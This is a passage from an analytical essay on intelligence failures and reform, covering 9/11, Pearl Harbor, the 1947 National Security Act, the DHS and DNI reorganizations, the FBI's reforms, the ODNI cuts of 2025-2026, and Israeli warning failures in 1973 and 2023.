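A broader version of the case against leaders is that policy was at fault. In an essay in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), the former CIA analyst Stephen Marrin argues that better intelligence does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, and that the problem before September 11 lay more with policy, or with the link between policy and intelligence, than with intelligence itself. The record offers some support for this. Clinton's 1995 directive on intelligence priorities put transnational terrorism in the lowest tier, and later officials added new priorities without removing old ones until the National Security Agency alone had some 1,500 formal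 requirements. Clarke conceded that the White House never gave the agencies good, systematic guidance. In the spring of 2001, Bush's attorney general, John Ashcroft, ranked terrorism below drug trafficking and gun crime in his department's budget. Zegart would attribute much of this to the incentives of office, which pull presidents and attorneys general toward other issues, but these officials still had a choice.

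### The argument that the CIA did adapt

Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center in the 1990s, challenges Zegart most directly. In *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, Pillar (2021) argues that the CIA changed early and on its own initiative. In 1986, it created the center, the first of its kind, by bringing together people from different offices and agencies despite considerable bureaucratic resistance. It created the bin Laden unit in a similar way, years before most people had heard of bin Laden. Pillar thinks this disproves the common idea that agencies reform only under outside pressure.

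Pillar adds that the work succeeded in the way that matters most, because it gave the government strategic warning, meaning notice that a certain kind of attack was likely. By early 2001, the intelligence agencies had named bin Laden's group as the top threat to the country. They failed to uncover this particular plot, so they could not give tactical warning of when and where the attack would come and who would carry it out. He thinks such tactical failures will recur, because a small group's innermost plans are always among the hardest things to discover.

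Pillar also rejects two popular diagnoses. The first is a wider "failure of imagination," which the 9/11 Commission stressed more than Zegart did, while putting less stress on organization, as Dahl points out in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind*. Pillar answers that terrorists had already tried to use hijacked planes as missiles, and that officials had certainly imagined such an attack but had no way to tell which of many imaginable attacks was coming. The second diagnosis is poor communication. Pillar says the channels were there, and that when he worked at the center, a senior FBI agent had the office between his and the chief's. In his account, people had too much in their in-boxes and were too slow to empty them.

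Pillar is defending an organization he helped to run, but he also saw it from the inside, and his first point seriously weakens Zegart's model. The model says that the nature of organizations makes reform from within very difficult, but a permanent cause like that cannot explain why the CIA was able to create the Counterterrorist Center. Pillar's point about strategic warning is also sound, at least for what Tenet told Congress and the White House.

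The CIA seems to have adapted early, and then much too slowly once the danger began to grow faster. A new unit with a dozen junior staff was a real change in 1996, but it was small compared with the threat after the embassy bombings. The center also did little long-range analysis, partly because its founders had placed it inside the clandestine service fifteen years earlier.

The al-Mihdhar case is the best test of Pillar's other claims, and it counts against them. The CIA did not need a spy in bin Laden's inner circle to put a known man with a known visa on a watchlist. Overwork may explain the lapse of January 2000, when the center was handling many operations at once, but it doesn't explain why a CIA analyst withheld the explanation from a New York agent who asked for it in person. The officer who read the old cables in May 2001 was working at the FBI under the kind of cross-assignment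 Pillar describes, yet he did not pass the relevant information to the colleagues around him who needed it.

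## The reorganizations after Pearl Harbor and after September 11

Twenty years after September 11, Zegart wrote in the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* that the reforms following the attacks were the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947. The 1947 restructuring followed the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and was also meant to get separate agencies to share what they knew. Over the next half century, officials and commissions kept proposing ways to complete it, including in the ignored studies of the 1990s, but little came of their proposals until September 11.

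### Pearl Harbor, signals and noise

On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and in hindsight some of those messages look like clear warnings.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, explained how the government missed the warnings of the attack. She is still best known, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), for her account of signals and noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, and noise is everything else the same officials receive, including reports that are irrelevant, false or about some other danger. People can pick out the signals after an attack because they know what happened, but beforehand a signal looks much like the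 noise around it.

In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and officers in Washington thought this request was more of the same kind of reporting. They did not pass it on to the commanders in Hawaii.

Those commanders did receive a warning on November 27 that war might be close. The Navy's version named the Philippines, Southeast Asia and Borneo as likely targets. The Army's commander thought the main danger was sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. He wrongly assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while the Navy's commander wrongly assumed that the Army was on full alert. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic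 Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling listed dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the sources of surprise.

Wohlstetter's evidence can support two remedies. If the trouble was that nobody saw all the pieces together, the government should bring them together in one place. But a central office would receive the noise as well as the signals, and might be no better at telling them apart. Wohlstetter leaned toward this second view and concluded that defense plans should work even without a certain warning. Congress had chosen centralization long before her book appeared. In 1946 a joint congressional investigation concluded that the country needed a unified command and a better intelligence system, according to *Central Intelligence* (Warner, 2001), a volume for the CIA's history staff. Wohlstetter's book might have reopened the question sooner, but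 according to Zegart, the Pentagon blocked its publication for five years, even though all its sources were unclassified.

### The National Security Act of 1947

The dispute over how to organize postwar intelligence began during the war. In November 1944, William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime spy agency, proposed a permanent central service that would answer only to the president. The secretaries of state, war and the navy would advise it. According to a State Department history, the Army and Navy opposed him, and one of their counterproposals explicitly rejected a national intelligence service. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, proposed that the FBI run a worldwide intelligence system.

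Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, distrusted secret agencies. When the FBI's intelligence work in Latin America came up, he said he was "very much against building up a gestapo." That September, he abolished the OSS and divided its staff between the State and War departments. He asked the State Department to lead the planning for a replacement, but its officials disagreed, and the Army and Navy took over.

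In January 1946, Truman set up a small Central Intelligence Group with no budget of its own. Its second director, Hoyt Vandenberg, wanted a controlling role in intelligence analysis, but the departments refused to put their analysts under a newcomer. A directive that July put him in charge of all "organized" spying abroad, but the Army argued that the term did not cover its own collection.

The bill that became the National Security Act was mainly about unifying the armed services. Truman's aides kept the section on intelligence as short as they could because they feared that any detail would give opponents something to attack and endanger the rest of the bill. Its shortness attracted attention instead, and Congress debated almost every word before passing more or less what the White House had written.

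The act created the CIA and gave its head, the director of central intelligence, the job of coordinating intelligence for the whole government. The director could inspect the foreign intelligence that other departments held, but those departments kept their own intelligence branches, which the director did not control. Warner calls the arrangement "coordination without control." In her earlier book *Flawed by Design* (1999), Zegart blames the Navy, War, State and Justice departments, which fought to protect their own intelligence work, for leaving the CIA without the authority it needed for its role.

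Some of the opposition had better motives. Many Americans distrusted concentrated power, so the act also denied the CIA police powers. Warner adds that separate agencies could provide a healthy competition of views. The ban was a sensible protection against a secret police, but it also deepened the division between foreign and domestic work that kept Khalid al-Mihdhar's name from reaching the FBI in 2000.

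### How opponents help to design agencies

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, set out the theory behind the politics of structure in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). He starts from the claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

Moe argues that laws are hard to pass in the United States, so a group that wants a new agency seldom has the votes to create it alone. Its opponents can therefore demand divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal. The agency's supporters also handicap it. They know that their opponents may win the next election and take over the agency, so they write detailed rules and deadlines into the law. These rules constrain the agency's own experts as well as a hostile future director. Presidents add further layers to gain control for themselves.

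One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which Congress created in 1970 over the objections of many businesses. The agency inspects workplaces, but Congress put research on workplace dangers in another department and had an independent commission hear appeals against penalties.

Few outside groups care much how the government organizes intelligence, so in Zegart's version of the theory, officials of rival agencies do most of the fighting. The events of 1945 to 1947 fit this well, though the Army and Navy mostly wanted to keep the CIA away from their own work rather than make it fail at everything. One weakness of the theory is that almost any clumsy feature of an agency will have had some supporter, so it is easy to find an opponent to blame afterward.

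A bad design can sometimes be repaired. The 1947 act also created the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defense policy, and gave legal standing to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Both began weak. Repair came sooner at the council, where presidents could act without a new law. According to *Flawed by Design*, several presidents used loopholes in the act to make its staff far more useful. The Joint Chiefs remained ineffective for nearly forty years, until Congress strengthened their chairman in 1986.

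Proposals to strengthen the director of central intelligence also came early. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* begins only two years after the act. Over the following decades, the National Security Council issued directives, three presidents issued executive orders, and Congress repeatedly amended the act in the 1990s. Zegart's claim that no president attempted a major reform in this period is therefore a little harsh, but none of these efforts changed the basic division of power. In an essay apparently drafted before September 11, Warner observed that the lack of any recent disaster seemed to favor keeping the structure "until some crisis proves it to be in dire need of repair."

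### The Department of Homeland Security

President Bush at first resisted calls for a new department. In June 2002, as Congress was investigating the missed clues, he proposed one, and he signed the Homeland Security Act that November. The department brought together about 180,000 employees from 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its founders wanted one official responsible for borders, transport security and disaster response, and one place where analysts would combine threat reports from the whole government.

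The department never got the authority to do that second job. Susan Glasser and Michael Grunwald reported in *The Washington Post* in 2005 that a handful of White House aides had designed the department in secret. The plan left out the CIA and the FBI, which held most of the intelligence on terrorism. The new secretary controlled the budgets and staff of the agencies inside the department but had no power over those two. In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved in, Bush announced a separate Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the director of central intelligence, which took over much of the work of combining reports.

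Even inside the department, the secretary's authority had limits. Congress had let the department write new rules on pay and discipline, but unions sued, judges blocked important parts, and the department eventually abandoned the rules. The 9/11 Commission counted at least 88 congressional committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the department, much as Zegart's model would predict.

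Evaluations of the Department of Homeland Security were mostly unfavorable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the department's creation on its list of high-risk programs in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee examined the department's support for fusion centers, the state and local offices that gather and share threat information. Investigators read 610 draft intelligence reports from thirteen months in 2009 and 2010. Department officials had cancelled nearly a third of them, and the investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers. It replied that the findings were out of date and overlooked the centers' practical help to investigations.

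The merger may also have left the country worse prepared for other dangers. FEMA lost its independence and some of its functions in the reorganization. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored much of what the agency had lost.

### The Director of National Intelligence

In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission proposed a single head of intelligence with real control over budgets and appointments. At the time, the Defense Department controlled about four-fifths of intelligence spending.

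The Pentagon's supporters fought the proposal, much as the War and Navy departments had in the 1940s. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill until it included a promise not to "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004.

In an essay for Immerman and colleagues, the historian Sarah-Jane Corke lists the new Director's four duties. The Director would be the president's main intelligence adviser, make the agencies work as "a single unified enterprise," set common standards for their staff and oversee their budgets. The powers that came with these duties were modest:

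- **Budget.** The Director decides what goes into the national intelligence budget proposal, but most of the money still reaches the agencies through their departments.
- **Moving money.** Without an agency head's consent, the Director could move less than $150 million a year, and less than 5 percent of that agency's funds.
- **Staff.** The Director could move up to 100 people into a new intelligence center during its first year. Other transfers required approval from the White House budget office and procedures agreed with the departments.
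- **Appointments.** The Director has a say in choosing the heads of most intelligence agencies but cannot fire them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the administration's request for the 2027 national intelligence budget as $81.9 billion. The original limit of $150 million would be less than 0.2 percent of that.

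The new office also took the leading role away from the CIA. Corke writes that this in effect demoted Porter Goss, the CIA's director, and that Goss and John Negroponte, the first Director, found it awkward even though they had known each other since Yale. Michael Hayden, who was the Director's deputy and later ran the CIA, thought the Director's success depended on "intangibles," such as political skill, closeness to the president and a good relationship with the CIA's head. These mattered in 2009, when Dennis Blair, then the Director, claimed the right to choose the senior US intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that had always gone to the CIA's local chief. The CIA objected, and the White House sided with it. Blair left the following year.

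Early evaluations of the office found much confusion. In 2008, its inspector general reported that most of the intelligence employees interviewed, including many senior officials, could not clearly explain what the office was for.

A harder test came on December 25, 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The bomb did not go off properly. The previous month, his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria that his son was in Yemen with extremists. The State Department misspelled the son's name when it checked its records and so missed his valid US visa. The National Counterterrorism Center had replaced the Terrorist Threat Integration Center and belonged to the Director's office. Its analysts did not connect the father's warning with reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian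 for an attack. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified fourteen failures and concluded that the center was not adequately organized for its mission.

The case closely resembles al-Mihdhar's. Both men had valid visas and were known to the agencies by name, and a watch list should have stopped them. But this time the agencies had shared the information. A White House review blamed their failure to understand it and follow it up, a weakness similar to the one Wohlstetter described in her study of Pearl Harbor.

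### The FBI after 2001

The 9/11 Commission considered a separate domestic intelligence agency, like Britain's MI5, and decided against it. The FBI therefore had to reform itself, though under great pressure from Congress and the White House.

Robert Mueller, who led the FBI until 2013, quickly made preventing terrorism its first priority and moved hundreds of agents out of criminal work. Headquarters took control of terrorism cases that field offices had run on their own, and every field office got an intelligence group. The number of joint terrorism task forces, in which FBI agents work with local police and other agencies, grew from 35 to more than 100. These changes directly addressed the failure to connect the three leads from the summer of 2001.

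The FBI's computers took much longer to change. Before the attacks, the bureau had planned to give its old case system a more convenient interface. Afterward it decided to replace the system with a new one, called Virtual Case File, and to do it fast. The FBI rejected the version that the contractor delivered in December 2003, and abandoned the project in 2005, the year Mueller told Congress that the new system did not work. He estimated that about $104 million of the project's $170 million cost was a complete loss. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed the failure on vague and changing requirements, weak management and frequent turnover among the officials in charge. The sense of urgency that the bureau had lacked before 2001 seems to have made this failure worse.

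The FBI hired another contractor in 2006 to build a replacement, Sentinel, for $425 million by the end of 2009. That project also fell behind, and in 2010 the bureau took over the remaining work with a small team of its own, which built the software in short stages and let agents try each one. Agents who could not search their files for "flight schools" in 2001 did not get a modern case system until July 2012, when Sentinel came into general use. Its budget had by then risen to $451 million.

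In 2015, a commission that Congress had ordered, made up of Bruce Hoffman, Edwin Meese and Timothy Roemer, reported on how well the FBI had carried out the reforms. It found measurable progress in intelligence and information sharing. But analysis and recruiting informants still lagged well behind the bureau's law enforcement skills, the commission found, and it called for urgent action. It studied five terrorism cases in detail, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and found that no informant had given the FBI information that helped prevent an attack in any of them.

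The Boston case also shows how information can still fail to reach the right person after a reorganization. The FBI had looked into Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two bombers, in 2011 after a warning from Russia, and had closed the inquiry. When he flew to Russia in 2012, a customs officer on the FBI's task force in Boston received an alert. Investigators later found no record that the officer had told the agent who had handled the inquiry. The bureau now had the kind of travel alert it had lacked before September 11, but the agent may not have learned of the trip.

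The FBI changed its priorities, staffing and chain of command within a few years, but the quality of its intelligence work and how much the bureau valued that work changed much more slowly.

### Whether centralization helped

The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11, and people who favor centralization give the new structure some of the credit. Michael Allen and Stephen Slick, who both worked on intelligence in Bush's White House, argued in 2015 that the Director's office had largely succeeded in getting the agencies to work together. They thought the National Counterterrorism Center was crucial to combining threat reports, and they warned that without the office the agencies would go back to hoarding information. Zegart, who expected little from reform when she wrote *Spying Blind*, acknowledged in 2021 that the agencies had achieved "stunning counterterrorism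 successes," including the operation against bin Laden.

In *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?* (2015), Rovner and Long replied to Allen and Slick that these successes had other causes. By the time the Director's office opened in April 2005, most of al Qaeda's leaders were dead, in prison or on the run, mostly because of the CIA and military special operations forces. A weakened al Qaeda probably couldn't have repeated September 11 whatever the government did about warning. Officials told Rovner and Long that the counterterrorism center worked well, but they pointed out that its predecessor was more than a year older than the 2004 act. They argued that the center succeeded because it managed counterterrorism strategy, which didn't require a Director above it, and that the extra layer sometimes created friction.

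They also saw a danger in sharing information. Edward Snowden, a contractor who took a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency, might not have been able to take so many if officials had not spent a decade urging everyone to share. They argue that the change after September 11 was in policy. Politicians who had paid little attention to al Qaeda became willing to spend a great deal of money and sacrifice many lives to destroy it.

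Paul Pillar, the former CIA officer who defended the agency's record before the attacks, has made a similar case in his 2021 essay and his book *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011). He thinks the public wanted a visible remedy, and reorganization is about the most visible one. The new offices also added boundaries that information had to cross.

The argument about timing is strong against the Director's office, which could not have caused what happened before it existed, but weaker against organizational change in general. Between 2001 and 2004, the government also removed most of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal cases, set up the threat center, and combined a dozen separate watch lists under a new Terrorist Screening Center. These organizational changes addressed the specific lapses in the al-Mihdhar case. The evidence better supports the conclusion that narrow fixes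 to known faults did more good than adding a Director above the agencies.

Nobody can be very sure how well the reorganizations worked, because there is no accepted way to measure the results. Richard Betts, who advised the intelligence agencies for decades, wrote in an essay for Immerman and colleagues that a huge effort had gone into training analysts better since the Cold War, but that he had "no idea" how anyone would measure whether it had made their work more accurate or influential.

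### Durbin's conditions for reform

Zegart's model does not explain why Congress passed major laws in 1947 and 2004 but not in the 1990s. Durbin (2017) addresses this in *The CIA and the Politics of US Intelligence Reform*, a study of reform attempts from the early Cold War to the years after September 11. He finds that success depends on two conditions that are present only at some times.

The first is consensus on foreign policy. If political leaders disagree about what dangers the country faces, they will also disagree about what its intelligence agencies should do. The second is that reformers must overcome the agencies' information advantage. Agencies know far more about their own work than outsiders do, and secrecy makes it easy for them to insist that a proposal would be unworkable or dangerous.

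Both conditions help explain the American record. In the 1990s, people did not agree on what should replace the Soviet Union as the main concern, and commissions could recommend changes but not require them. After September 11, nearly everyone agreed on the threat, and the Joint Inquiry and the 9/11 Commission read the agencies' files and published much of what they found, including evidence against the agencies that might otherwise have stayed secret.

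But we can learn more from these conditions about when reform is possible than about whether it will be any good. Congress passed the 2004 act less than five months after the commission's report. There was consensus on terrorism but not on who should control the Pentagon's intelligence money, and the Pentagon got most of what it wanted on that point. Durbin's and Moe's accounts are therefore fairly compatible, since a crisis can force opponents to accept a new agency while leaving them enough influence to weaken it.

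### The Director's office in 2025 and 2026

Members of both parties complained that the Director's office had grown too large. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled in his *Floor Speech on ODNI Reform* (2026) that an aide from the office had told senators about its new "fusion cell" on the Islamic State. Senator Dan Coats, who later became Director, replied that they would soon need a fusion cell for their fusion cells. Cotton called the office "something of a failed experiment itself." CBS News reported that he introduced a bill in 2025 to cap its full-time staff at 650. Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, agreed that the office needed thoughtful reform but did not trust the Trump administration to carry it out.

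The exact size of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is secret. Peterson (2025), in *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, gave a figure of nearly 1,850, while congressional aides later said it had about 2,000 people in January 2025. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, announced that she would cut its staff by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. According to an ODNI fact sheet, more than 500 people had already gone.

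About 1,300 staff remained when Gabbard left in June 2026. President Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no experience in national security, and asked him to begin cutting more staff. By late July the office was little more than half the size it had been eighteen months earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*). On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent Director, Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

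The cuts largely spared the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of the office most closely tied to September 11. They fell heavily on the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. The council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Joint estimates on terrorism had also dwindled before 2001. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, told reporters that nobody had explained what the office should look like "other than it should be smaller."

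None of this required Congress to change the law. Much of the staff was on loan from the CIA and other agencies, so Pulte could shrink the office by sending them back. The statute protected the office's existence and formal duties, but not its staff.

A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in August 2026 would go further by abolishing several councils and units under the Director and limiting the counterterrorism center to international terrorism. It would also confine the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to foreign threats and forbid it to collect information on Americans. There are good civil liberties reasons for such limits, and both offices would still cover a foreign terrorist like al-Mihdhar. But the bill would narrow two bodies that Congress created partly to connect foreign and domestic intelligence.

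Jay Clayton became Director in August and soon began to reverse course. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he wanted the office to return to its "traditional" functions, including coordination among the agencies. By November, he was asking some of the borrowed officers to come back, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

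If Rovner and Long are right, a smaller office may do little harm, and some of the cuts may have been overdue. But the speed of the reversal suggests that Pulte made the cuts without deciding what the office needed to do. In Israel, a reform made after one surprise attack had weakened by the time of the next. The United States has not yet suffered a second attack on the scale of September 11, so it is still unclear how much it has lost by letting its own reforms weaken.

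## Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and 2023

On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had been telling the government that war was unlikely. A commission of inquiry traced the mistake to a fixed assumption about Egypt and proposed several ways to have someone challenge such assumptions in future. Fifty years and a day later, on another Jewish holiday, the Palestinian group Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Military intelligence had again explained away evidence that an attack was coming.

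Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had the main responsibility for warning of an attack in both 1973 and 2023. Few other cases show as directly whether a reform lasts when the reformers know what caused the surprise attack. The legislative obstacles in Zegart's model explain little here, because the cabinet normally controls Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

### The concept of 1973

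Israelis still call Aman's assumption "the concept." Aman's analysts believed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, until it had enough air power to support a major ground offensive. They also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so Aman concluded that neither country would attack for at least several years.

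*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from a US defense research institute, traces the error to Aman's assumption that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. But Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted to draw Israel into a costly war that would force it to negotiate over Sinai. He did not need to defeat Israel to do that, so he could go to war without the aircraft Egypt lacked.

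Once analysts accepted the concept, they could fit almost any evidence to it. When Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal in the autumn of 1973, the analysts took this for an exercise. They thought Syria was reinforcing its border because it feared an Israeli attack. Recent experience seemed to support them. Israel's army had gone on alert that spring over reports of a coming war, and Eliyahu Zeira, the head of Aman, had correctly predicted that none would come.

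Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, who followed the Egyptian army for Israel's Southern Command, wrote on October 1 and again on October 3 that the exercise might conceal preparations for war. His superior did not pass the papers on. Aman's leaders held to the concept until the morning of the attack.

### What the Agranat Commission changed

Within weeks of the war, the government set up a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission concluded that Aman had ample warning but ignored it because of the concept. It recommended removing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, but did not hold the prime minister, Golda Meir, or her defense minister responsible. Oren (2022) points out in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that Israelis still argue about whether the commission blamed the right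 people. Bruce Riedel, a former US intelligence analyst whom Hanauer and Connell quote, thinks the political leaders believed in the concept as deeply as the officers did.

The commission was also troubled that Israel's leaders had received only Aman's assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post, the commission wanted the Foreign Ministry to do more research and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to make its own assessments. It also proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. The reform also created a small Review Department inside Aman to argue the opposite case. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite seems likely."

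This devil's advocate unit appeared to be working well a generation later. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, described a staff of experienced officers who wrote papers against Aman's own assessments and sent them directly to Aman's head and the main decision-makers. He had run Aman's research division until shortly before, so he knew the unit well but also had some reason to describe it favorably.

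The rival centers of assessment fared worse. Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got research branches, but Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds that Aman kept its dominant position in advising the government, including on whether a war was coming. Every public commission on the question had wanted more variety. Roll blames institutional resistance and politicians' lack of resolve to overcome it. These are close to Zegart's first two obstacles, and they were enough to stall much of the reform in Israel, which has nothing like the US Congress.

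### The belief that Hamas wanted quiet

By 2023 Israel had a new concept, about Gaza. In inquiries the army released in February 2025, investigators concluded that commanders had overrated the effect of an eleven-day war in May 2021. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the army thought Hamas had suffered heavy losses and would not risk another major fight. It regarded Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, as a pragmatist. Israeli leaders also did not expect Hamas to give up the wages that thousands of Gazans were earning in Israel and the funds that Gulf states were sending.

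Israeli military intelligence also thought Hamas was too weak to mount a large attack. Southern Command's worst-case scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen fighters crossing the border at six to eight places. On October 7, thousands of people came through 114 breaches, under cover of almost 4,000 rockets.

Investigators learned from prisoner interrogations and documents the army captured in Gaza how wrong Israel had been to believe that Hamas was deterred. According to DW, Hamas had begun discussing a large attack after an earlier war in 2014. It considered launching one in May 2021, during the war that Israel thought had deterred it.

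### The plan called Jericho Wall

Israel obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018. In May 2022, Aman got a much more detailed version of about forty pages, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to attack on a holiday or a Sabbath, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then overrun military bases and villages. Hanauer and Connell write that the real attack followed the plan almost exactly.

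Some officers took the plan seriously. In July 2022, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, briefed senior commanders on "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and described it as the gravest threat their forces faced. But most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described an army that Hamas hoped to build one day. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes in detail how little they did about it. The Operations Directorate held two discussions in 2022 and took no extra measures. That November, Southern Command summarized its view of a future war in about sixty pages. One page dealt with a large attack above ground, which the command called a "raid," not an invasion.

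The plan also illustrates structural secrecy. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023 after running both Aman and Southern Command, has said that nobody told him about Jericho Wall until about two weeks into the war. Some of the senior officers who reviewed the 2022 version did not know that Israel had found the core of it four years earlier. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that those officers might have asked for more troops if they had known how long Hamas had been working on it. A plan that an enemy keeps improving for years is harder to dismiss as fantasy, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

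### Warnings from junior staff

Two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in Aman insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The best known, identified only as V., worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In July 2023, she reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were training twice a week to seize Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A senior officer in the unit answered that the scenario was "completely imaginary."

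The sentries who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women doing their military service, saw some of the same preparations. They reported practice attacks on mock villages and a mock tank, and men who came to the fence with maps. Superiors told one sentry that the men were only farmers, and a commander threatened another sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense."

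Hanauer and Connell think officers discounted these warnings partly because they came from women and partly because of Aman's rigid hierarchy. Both explanations seem plausible. But Siman-Tov was a man, and his superiors also discounted his warnings in 1973, so low rank may have been enough for a warning to be dismissed.

A source in Gaza also warned Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which in 2023 meant the last week of September. Shin Bet managers did not pass the report up because they reasoned that, if it was true, they would soon hear it from other sources too.

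By the time Hamas attacked in 2023, Israel had given up several ways of monitoring it. In 2021, Aman had cut the number of people in Unit 8200 who covered Gaza and ended their night and weekend work. The attack came early on a Saturday morning. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which the attackers carried, because it considered this a waste of effort. Only three people in the Gaza Division were still following Hamas's ground forces.

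### The barrier and the last night

Confidence in the border barrier made the warnings seem less urgent. The barrier cost about $1.5 billion and had sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, so the army thought it could keep fewer soldiers nearby. Hanauer and Connell point out that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice. Hamas had studied the sensors and quickly destroyed them or cut their power. According to Dawn (2025), the army's investigators later concluded that it had relied too much on "intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone."

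Israeli intelligence had one more chance to anticipate the attack in the hours before it began, when it noticed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done this before during exercises. Halevi's staff woke him at 3:30 a.m., and he and other commanders decided that it was probably another exercise and left the border defenses as they were. Halevi did order Aman to go over its information again and question whether Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier request of this kind from anyone so senior. The attack began about three hours after Halevi was woken. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said afterward that an hour's warning would have been enough for him to prepare.

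### The official inquiries

Israel's security agencies have investigated themselves at length. In March 2025, Shin Bet admitted that it had known of the invasion plan since 2018 and had not thought it realistic (Michigan Public, 2025). In November 2025, a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, published its main conclusions after reviewing 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewing 80 officials. It named six causes, including a mistaken picture of Hamas and a failure to deal with Jericho Wall. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel said the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite." It also found that the army could have given a clear warning from what it learned the night before the attack.

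Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining how the army handled Jericho Wall and was still doing so in July 2026. Israel National News reported that he told an audience the plans had been "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade. He was shocked to learn that some people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts who knew the culture.

None of these investigators had authority to examine the government. Only a state commission of inquiry like Agranat's could do that, and Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister during the attack, long refused to set one up. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) describes three years of dispute over who would choose the members. In July 2026, Netanyahu's coalition advanced a bill to create a six-member committee instead of a state commission.

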